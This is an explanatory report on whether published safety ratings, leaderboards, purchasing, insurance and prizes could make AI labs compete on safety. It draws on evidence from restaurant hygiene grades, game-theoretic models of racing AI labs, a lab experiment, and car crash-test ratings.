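# Competition metrics for AI safety: can ratings, leaderboards, purchasing, insurance and prizes make labs compete to be safer?

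## How a published score can change what companies compete on

A safety metric is a published score, grade or pass mark meant to show how safe a product or company is, such as the crash-test stars on a new car or the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. The body that produces the metric, the rater, can be a government agency, a charity, an insurer or a company. Raters usually hope that people will avoid dangerous products and that the makers will respond to losing customers by making those products safer.

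AI labs already compete on published scores. When OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a model, outside testers run it through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and rank it against its rivals on public leaderboards. Most of these scores measure capability, such as how well the model writes code or solves math problems. Safety metrics are meant to score safety in the same way, with money or reputation tied to the results, so that a lab would lose business for being careless, much as it now does when its models are less capable than its rivals'.

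### Five links between a score and a safer product

Publishing a number does not make anything safer by itself. Five things have to hold, one after another:

1. The score tracks real risk, so that a product with a better score really is less likely to hurt someone.
2. Someone with money or power sees the score.
3. That party rewards the better score, for instance by buying the product or taking a job with the company.
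4. The company finds it cheaper to improve the product than to game the score. Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in the safety the score stands for.
5. Harm falls.

A score has no effect if nobody reads it, however accurate it is. If a popular score measures the wrong thing, it may be worse than no score, because companies will spend their money on the wrong thing.

Scholars who study public disclosure often cite the restaurants of Los Angeles. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast three evenings of hidden-camera footage from unsanitary kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants post their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but now diners could see the results. Restaurants that scored 90 or more posted an A, those in the 80s a B, those in the 70s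 a C, and those with lower scores the number itself. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) tracks 13,544 of these restaurants through their inspection and tax records from 1996 to 1998.

A restaurant's score depended partly on the deductions chosen for each violation and on the inspector, so a higher score did not necessarily mean lower risk. Inspectors started at 100 and took off set amounts: five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches, two for a working but dirty toilet. The county average rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, but Jin and Leslie estimate that about eight of those points came from a change in the marking scheme in July 1997, before any cards existed, and about two more from a smaller change in March 1998. They estimate that compulsory cards added 4.4 points, or roughly 5 percent. Restaurants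 in cities where posting was still voluntary gained 3.25 points, though they may have been preparing for it to become compulsory. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) mentions earlier work by Ho on New York, where scores varied so much between inspectors that the grades were unreliable.

Diners in Los Angeles saw the cards and acted on them. Before 1998, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue, presumably because customers knew very little about it. When posting was compulsory, A-grade restaurants took in 5.7 percent more than before the cards, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue rose by 0.7 percent at B restaurants and fell by 1 percent at C restaurants. Where people see a score also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with the review site Yelp and the city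 of San Francisco, found that putting existing hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. A pop-up alert for the worst cases cut those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive a second.

A Los Angeles restaurant that scored 89 had a strong reason to find one more point, since an A was worth about $13,000 a year more than a B. The owner could fix a problem such as a faulty refrigerator or hope for a lenient inspector, and many inspectors do seem to have been lenient. Scores were spread smoothly before the grade cards were introduced, but afterwards a tall spike appeared at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie find it more plausible that inspectors overlooked the occasional violation to spare restaurants a B than that owners cleaned just enough to reach the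 cut-off.

Lenient inspectors can raise a restaurant's score but cannot reduce hospital admissions, so Jin and Leslie examined admissions for food-borne illness and estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut them by 20 percent. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grading. Ho and colleagues found that people cited the illness result in 61 percent of the policy debates they identified.

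The Los Angeles result has not held up well. Ho and colleagues, who were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle, extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They found that before the grade cards were introduced, southern California had gone through the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to southern Californian counties that had never changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (Jin and Leslie, 2019) reported that the decline is pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of the south. It suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too.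 That is possible, but a fading outbreak explains the same pattern without assuming any spillover.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody in this exchange has overturned them. The best-known success of public grading therefore shows that customers responded and scores rose, but it remains unclear whether grading prevented any salmonella infections. This is partly because Los Angeles County had only 309 to 431 such hospital admissions a year, so one outbreak could hide a modest improvement. The problem is much worse for tail risks, which are very unlikely but very large losses. A rater of AI labs could wait decades to learn whether highly rated labs cause fewer catastrophes, and the evidence might come from a catastrophe.

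### Goodhart's law, and grades versus rankings

The spike at 90 is a small example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes worse once people start rewarding it. A restaurant's score mostly reflected how the staff ran the kitchen when little money depended on it, but once $13,000 a year was at stake, it also reflected the inspector's sympathy for the owner.

This can happen without anyone cheating. A restaurant with a score of 88 can reach an A by scrubbing its toilet, which earns two points, without fixing its warm refrigerator. Economists have modeled mathematically how effort shifts toward whatever earns points. Ho and colleagues cite research which concluded that public report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals then selected their patients. The law describes a tendency, though, and the amount of harm depends on how much easier it is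 to game the score than to improve.

The letter grades in Los Angeles were an absolute standard, so a restaurant with 90 points earned an A however well other restaurants did. Absolute standards are easy to act on, since a buyer can refuse anything below an A, but they become less useful as more restaurants meet them. The Transparency Policy Project reports that 58 percent of restaurants received an A when the programme began and 83 percent did by 2003. Eventually such a score can reach saturation, where nearly everyone gets the top mark and the score no longer separates good from bad. Even before then, the letter grades gave a restaurant no reason to improve its score from 91 to 99.

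A ranking, which orders companies against each other, cannot saturate in quite that way, because some company is always last. It can also remove the effect of inflated scores. Jin and Leslie used relative positions for part of their analysis in case the absolute scores were arbitrary or inflated. But the most careful of five careless labs still ranks first, and if its lead is comfortable, it can relax. Because a lab can rise in a ranking only if another falls, each also has a reason to keep good safety techniques to itself. When a risk could kill large numbers of people, a lab that is safer than its competitors may still not be safe enough, and only an absolute standard is meant to test whether it is.

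### Whose safety the customer pays for

A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C hygiene grade is protecting her own health. Restaurant hygiene is mostly private safety, meaning it protects the buyer. Economists would expect customers to pay for that protection, and in Los Angeles they did. External safety protects people who neither bought nor made the product, and customers seldom pay much for it. For example, a van with a filthy exhaust delivers parcels as well as a clean one does, but people on the pavement breathe the fumes.

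Some AI safety directly benefits the buyer. A firm that gives an AI agent access to its computers does not want the agent to delete or leak the customer database, and will pay for a model that is less likely to. But reducing catastrophic risk mostly benefits other people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed ten million people at random. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. Yet in a world of eight billion people, any one buyer's chance of dying in the disaster would be about one in eight million a year, and switching to a safer rival would hardly reduce even that, because everyone else would go on using the dangerous model. By contrast, the buyer gets the full benefit of a lower price or a faster answer.

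Some external protections inconvenience the buyer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs filters that block content related to chemical and biological weapons. The filters protect other people, but a legitimate biologist who buys access gains nothing from them and may have requests refused.

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. The public would bear any losses that the company and its insurers could not pay for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus said little about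 the risks to the rest of the public. This imbalance is unsurprising because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it shows that capital markets require companies to disclose potential losses to investors rather than to the public at large.

### Four levers

If ordinary customers won't pay for external safety, the reward has to come from elsewhere, or some customers have to be responsible for more than their own interests. There are four main ways to reward safety.

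| Lever | Who pays | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards and ratings | Customers, recruits and investors who prefer the higher scorer | A better published score or rank |
| Purchasing | A large buyer, often a government | Meeting the conditions of the contract |
| Insurance | The insured company, through its premium | A lower expected cost of claims |
| Prizes | A sponsor such as a government, foundation or company | A specified result, such as a flaw found or a problem solved |

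Purchasing, insurance and prizes differ in how far they can encourage companies to protect the general public. A government can require that protection as a condition of buying software because it is spending the public's money. An insurer cares about harm to strangers only as far as a court would make the policyholder pay for it. A prize sponsor can reward any result its budget allows, but it must be able to describe that result in advance.

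### A race to the top, or to the bottom

People disagree about what competition does to AI labs, and this disagreement underlies all four levers. When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described a "race to the top" as a situation in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. The policy is a safety framework, which is a lab's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic hoped rivals would copy it, and some published similar frameworks.

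Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives hiring as the main example of how this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. This is his own account, and he has a stake in the theory, but the mechanism is plausible. It matters here because recruits may care about external safety in a way that customers do not. A trustworthy score would let recruits compare labs without relying on reputation.

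Others expect commercial pressure to outweigh safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes safety as a collective action problem in which all the labs would be better off if they all took care, but each believes it gains by cutting corners. It proposes that labs work together on safety, with clearer antitrust law to permit this. Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the view that commercial pressure will prevail. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will not slow down at the frontier unless the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI.

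Labs can also copy each other's weaker safety practices. When Anthropic revised its policy, the research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, hoped that other labs would adopt the new public risk reports, but worried that they would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, doubts that labs will follow each other's example much if they do not trust each other, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*. OpenAI's leaders, in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), credited competition with driving progress and proposed shared safety standards.

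The two camps partly agree. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and Felstead grants that labs may find some profit in safety if the market or the fear of regulation demands it. They differ over whether that race or the incentive to be safe is stronger. A practice that costs little and appeals to recruits will probably spread whichever camp is right. Labs have less reason to adopt a precaution that delays a release by three months, or makes the product a little worse for its buyers, to protect people who don't buy it. A published score can change a lab's decision in such a case only if somebody makes a high score worth more to the lab than the lost time or quality.

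## What models and experiments show about racing AI labs

A safety metric could make a race between labs less reckless by increasing the reward for care, reducing the reward for a head start, or changing what each lab believes its rivals are doing. Economists study such races with game theory. They write down what each player wants and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

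### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

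A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams' rivalry is measured by "enmity", e, which is 0 if a team does not mind a rival succeeding and 1 if it finds that as bad as a disaster. Less enmity always makes the race safer, but more knowledge about capabilities can make it more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The probability rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if both capabilities are public.

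A team that doesn't know how capable its rivals are may already be comfortably ahead, in which case cutting corners would only endanger a win it would have had anyway. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a narrow lead knows it can be overtaken. At full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving enmity lowers the 33 and 42 percent chances of disaster to 19 and 23 percent. With five teams at full enmity, the chance is 60 percent even when no team has any information about capabilities, and 67 percent in the other two cases.

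These results depend on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption and found that competitors compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but have more reason to skimp on safety when they discover that they are close.

AI labs already know a good deal about each other's capabilities from public leaderboards. Publishing a safety metric would reveal something closer to s, a team's level of caution. In this model nobody rewards a team for its caution, so the team benefits from it only by avoiding a disaster.

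### The value of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified a similar race among three labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety gets a fixed 5 percent, the lab chooses a share x for capability research, and customers get the rest.

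More research compute brings a lab to the end of the period sooner, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace. Safety researchers learn something every month, and a year of their work cuts the danger of every later stage by about 64 percent, so a lab that rushes reaches the most dangerous stages knowing less. But a slow lab spends longer with each dangerous model in use.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 means 75 percent. The central quantity is the "value of a month":

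V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x)

H′(x) is how fast cumulative hazard H rises as all the labs raise x, the share of their compute they spend on research, and τ(x) is how many months that increase in x saves. V is therefore the hazard added for each month saved, or the hazard removed by taking a month longer. When the labs spend half their compute on research, V is 8.3 percent a month, so taking one more month would lower H by about 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

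Suppose first that a common rule sets x for every lab to maximise their combined payoff. Slowing every lab equally does not change who wins, so a month's delay only postpones their profits. Gan sets the loss from waiting, r, at 0.25 percent a month. The rule would slow the labs until V fell to r.

A lab choosing alone stops much earlier, where

V(x) = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, here three. A lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the hazard, so a month's delay has to be three times as valuable before the lab will accept it. This makes the first term, Nr, 0.75 percent. The second term reflects the contest for commercial leadership. The prize is a share π of the industry's final value, here one half, and κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. Gan's κ is 0.075 a month, so a lab with a year's lead over a rival has about 2.5 times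 the rival's odds. With two rivals, the contest adds 7.5 percent. The total is about 8.3 percent, 33 times the common rule's threshold.

The table gives Gan's results, except that the 16 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival times.

| What changes | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
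| Every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% |
| A head start counts half as much (κ is halved) | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A common rule delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A safety metric that pushed every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The labs would offset some of the benefit, because faster safety learning makes speed less dangerous and they would respond by raising the share of compute they spend on research until none was left for customers. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4.1 percent. For this reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits from September 2026, will not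 slow the race.

The gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent probably overstates what a realistic rule could add, because the 4.1 percent figure assumes no limit on delay. With safety spending at 5 percent, such a rule would delay AI by more than four extra years, which few governments would accept. A common rule limited to a 12-month delay, with the same safety spending, leaves a 47 percent probability. Halving κ lowers the probability nearly as much. Gan doesn't model safety scores, but large buyers might lower κ by choosing partly on safety, so that being first mattered less.

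A score that persuaded only one of the three labs to slow down would achieve much less. If that lab cut its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if all three followed the rule.

### What Gan assumed

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75 percent, from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent if regulators cap each company's risk, and Gan used that figure to work out how productive safety research is. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their compute for capability research, then chose κ to make that an equilibrium. So the model shows how strong the contest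 would have to be to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that the contest is that strong.

No value of κ makes the model reproduce labs spending half their compute on research if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Both cases are plausible. Gan cites forecasts with median takeoff periods of 9 to 18 months, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, although the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. In these cases, the model's labs don't slow down. With κ at its usual value and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, they spend all the compute they can on research.

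The 69-month result rests on generous assumptions about delay. One is that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, which means nearly 3,000-fold growth over that time. Another is that safety research keeps producing benefits at a steady rate. If it produced none, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

The model omits two things that matter for safety metrics. It leaves customer revenue out of a lab's payoff, so it cannot show what would happen if buyers paid more for a safer product. The common rule also maximises only the labs' combined payoff, which leaves out everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. If the rule counted their safety too, it would presumably favour even more delay.

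### Why labs might race anyway, or stop

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and having more firms shifts the industry's resources toward speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do this "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. If that is right, a safety metric that only convinced labs of the danger would not stop them from racing.

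The same model is more encouraging about restraint by a single firm. If one company can credibly commit to moving cautiously and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is large relative to what each lab keeps without winning, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, where rivals don't change speed. A score that helped a lab prove its caution could therefore slow its rivals or leave their speed unchanged.

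Labs may also slow down together without a government. In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and sticks to it, so it cannot punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, where 1 is a firm's top speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. The firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

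Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an "effective hazard". A firm's profit grows at rate α as its capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible because either firm would gain by breaking away. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but always racing is not. Between these thresholds, both are possible, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

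In one of their examples, both firms would rather pace together than race, but neither wants to pace alone. The example has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, which puts the two cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two. For two level firms, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit flow, compared with 0.345 for racing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing.

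Published information could help most in this middle case, since a firm needs some assurance that its rival is pacing too. Suppose rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, six months after building it. With g = 1/2, a firm that secretly races gains three months' worth of top-speed progress before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for hazards in this middle range, pacing can survive only if the lag before rivals see progress is short enough. They suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track a firm's internal models. Transparency does not guarantee pacing, however, because racing remains an equilibrium with any lag. When the hazard is low, pacing does not last even with full transparency.

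### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited paid volunteers online and paired them to play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units of game money, worth £2.

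The winner could lose everything, though. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk of this, depending on the group, and one who had played it in half the rounds faced half that risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe in the 90 percent group would average about 7 each.

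Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task would predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main regressions, people chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

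People were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, a rival's unsafe move more than doubled the odds. In another, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057, against 0.05). The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was significant in one full regression (p = 0.048) but not in another that left out people's opening moves (p = 0.113).

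The experiment provides decent evidence that players copy their rivals in this game, but only a hint that falling behind makes them reckless. Neither result establishes a cause, because each move depends on everything that happened before it. Every player had a rival, so the experiment also cannot show whether they would have been more careful without one.

A two-person game with a £2 prize is very different from competition between AI companies. Firms have boards, lawyers, regulators and reputations, and they make decisions over months rather than within two minutes. These differences might make a firm more careful than an anonymous player, but the billions of dollars that depend on winning might make it less careful. Unsafe players could hurt only themselves, whereas real labs put strangers at risk, so the game cannot show how much labs would care about harming others.

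### What rivals would learn from a ranking

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals tends to make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it can help firms hold back. The results differ largely because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond if a rival speeds up. Armstrong's teams can therefore use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of a response discourages firms from speeding up in the first place. AI labs release models repeatedly, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless a lab believes that its next model will decide the race.

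Raters therefore need to be careful about what they publish along with a safety score. Detailed results from a safety test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon also show rivals how capable the model is. Information about a lab's precautions, such as its spending on safety research, reveals less about its models' capabilities.

The experiment's players fell behind in a race for speed and received no safety score, so their behavior does not show that a lab ranked last on safety would become more reckless. The copying result is more relevant. If labs behave at all like the players, a ranking in which a careless lab prospers could encourage others to be careless, and clear evidence that a rival is taking precautions could encourage them to take precautions too. However, the players always saw each other's moves, so the experiment did not test whether publishing them helps.

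A ranking shows only the order of the labs, so a lab cannot learn from it whether its rivals are holding back. To find out, the lab needs absolute figures for each rival, covering unreleased models, soon enough to respond.

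## Crash-test ratings for cars

The US government has crashed new cars into barriers and published the results since 1978. Raters in Europe, Japan and Australia do the same, and so does an American institute funded by insurers. Crashes killed 42,643 people in the United States in 2003, so researchers have enough data to compare the ratings with deaths on real roads. This makes cars a good case for studying each step from a published score to a fall in harm.

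### One test, from barrier to grade

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced its small overlap test in 2012. A car is driven at 40 miles per hour into a rigid barrier that overlaps only 25 percent of its width, on the driver's side. The test imitates a crash in which the front corner of a car hits another vehicle, a tree or a utility pole. Such crashes are hard to survive because the impact often misses the car's main frame, as IIHS explains in *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The compartment around the driver then has to withstand much of the force.

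A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, and its sensors record 32 measurements, such as the acceleration of its head and the compression of its chest. Engineers measure how far the crash moved ten points on the car's interior and door frame. They also study high-speed video to see whether the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. The video matters because the dummy represents only one size of person. If its head slides off the airbag but hits nothing, a driver of a different height might still hit their head.

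IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2024) sets out how these results become a grade. Each of six components gets a grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The dummy's breastbone, for example, can move inward by up to 50 millimetres for a good chest grade, 60 for an acceptable one and 75 for a marginal one. The worst measurement for each part of the body determines its grade, so excellent results on the others cannot make up for a bad one. Each component graded below good adds demerits to the car's total.

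| Demerits for each component graded | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck; chest | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Car's structure; restraints and dummy movement; thighs and hips | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Legs and feet | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A car with 0 to 3 demerits gets an overall rating of good, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 19 marginal, and 20 or more poor. Head and chest injuries are the most likely to kill, so a poor grade for either makes the overall rating poor.

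Suppose the dummy's breastbone moves 55 millimetres, which makes the chest grade acceptable (2 demerits), and one foot accelerates at 170 g, which makes the grade for legs and feet acceptable (1 demerit). The dummy's head also slides partly off the airbag. That counts as one restraint fault, but a car can have one such fault and still get a good grade for restraints. If everything else is good, the total is 3 demerits and the car rates good. If the steering wheel also shifts sideways by 11 centimetres, it exceeds the 10-centimetre limit, which counts as a second fault. The restraints grade then drops to acceptable, the total rises to 5, and the car rates only acceptable.

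### Who runs the tests

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*, and about a decade later it became an independent research organisation. Insurers still provide all its funding. IIHS's *Membership* lists more than 100 supporting insurers, which together write 94 percent of the liability premiums for private cars in the United States. Because these companies pay for crashes, they have a reason to want fewer crashes.

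The US government's ratings come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and taxpayers pay for them. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how the agency gives cars one to five stars for their performance in frontal crashes, side crashes and a rollover test. At the time, NHTSA ran its crash tests 5 miles per hour faster than the tests cars had to pass by law, to make differences between models clearer.

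Euro NCAP, backed by European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies, also awards up to five stars. Carmakers do not have to take part, but it tests about 90 percent of models, according to What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*. A car that barely met the legal minimum would earn roughly one star.

### Do good ratings sell cars?

IIHS first looked for an effect on sales by asking dealers. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, interviewed managers at 206 of the 314 Volvo dealerships in the United States soon after the Volvo S60 did well in the new test. Dealers who gave sales figures had sold 41 percent more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before. A year later, Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, repeated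 the exercise with two other models. Sales of the Subaru Forester, which won an award, rose by 14 percent, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which was rated poor, fell by 2 percent.

These surveys are weak evidence. The rater ran them itself, included only dealers who chose to share their figures, and compared a single week with the one before. Sales of all Subarus rose 11 percent in the same week, so the Forester did only slightly better than the rest of the range. The award may have drawn people to showrooms, where they bought other Subarus, or Subaru may have had a good week for unrelated reasons. If the Patriot figure is right, a bad grade did Jeep little harm.

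A safe car may also be newer or better made, so a more careful estimate has to separate the effect of an award from the qualities of the cars that win it. IIHS often changes the results a car needs to win its annual award, the Top Safety Pick, and *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) used these changes to separate the two.

| Minimum result for a Top Safety Pick | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
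|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overlap, driver's side | Acceptable | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | None | None | None | None | Acceptable |
| Headlights | None | None | None | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Crash-prevention technology | None | Basic | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| Four older crash and seat tests | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |

A model with marginal headlights could win the award in 2017 and lose it in 2018 without any change to the car. Duong and Scott compared sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019 while holding each model's test results constant, so that only the changing criteria separated winners from losers. They found that the award raised a model's sales by about 11 percent, which would lift an average model's market share from 0.6 to 0.66 percent. As a check, they applied the criteria from earlier years, which should no longer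 have mattered to buyers, and found no significant effect.

Their standard error implies a wide range, from almost nothing to about 22 percent. Carmakers and dealers also advertise the award, so buyers were not responding to IIHS alone, but that distinction doesn't matter to a carmaker deciding whether to strengthen a car. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, used national sales to estimate what recognition for safety was worth over a model's first two years. The median was $48 million in profit, before the fixed costs of improving the car, but for a quarter of models it was below $17 million.

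### Stronger cars and fewer deaths

When the small overlap test began, about 10 percent of the vehicles that IIHS tested rated good, and 40 percent rated poor. By 2023, virtually all the vehicles it tested rated good. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers made structural changes to 97 models in the test's first four years, most commonly by strengthening the compartment around the occupants. Nearly three quarters of these models rated good after the changes.

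Carmakers tend to make such changes when they redesign a model, which they do only about every five years. Liu and colleagues found that a model had about a 14 percent chance of newly earning an IIHS award in a year with a major redesign, compared with 3 percent in other years. A rater therefore has to wait a while to tell whether a new test is working.

*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) tested whether the stronger cars saved lives by comparing, across ratings, the share of drivers in frontal crashes who died. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, it found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11 percent for acceptable vehicles and a statistically insignificant 5 percent for marginal ones.

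The 12 percent reduction covers frontal crashes of every kind, because federal crash records do not identify small overlap crashes. Earlier IIHS research found that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in an older test. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and accounted for the whole benefit, deaths in those crashes would have fallen by nearly half.

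Studies that focus on the type of crash in the test find larger effects. IIHS (2025) reports that drivers of vehicles rated good in its original side test were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The moderate overlap test is an older frontal test that uses 40 percent of the car's width. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) examined head-on crashes between vehicles rated in that test and found that the odds of death were 74 percent lower for the driver of the good vehicle than for the driver of the poor one. But the confidence interval ran from 28 to 91 percent, and in a broader set of two-vehicle crashes the estimate was 34 percent and not statistically significant. IIHS now gives 46 percent for head-on crashes between similar vehicles, well inside Farmer's interval.

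### Safer cars or safer drivers?

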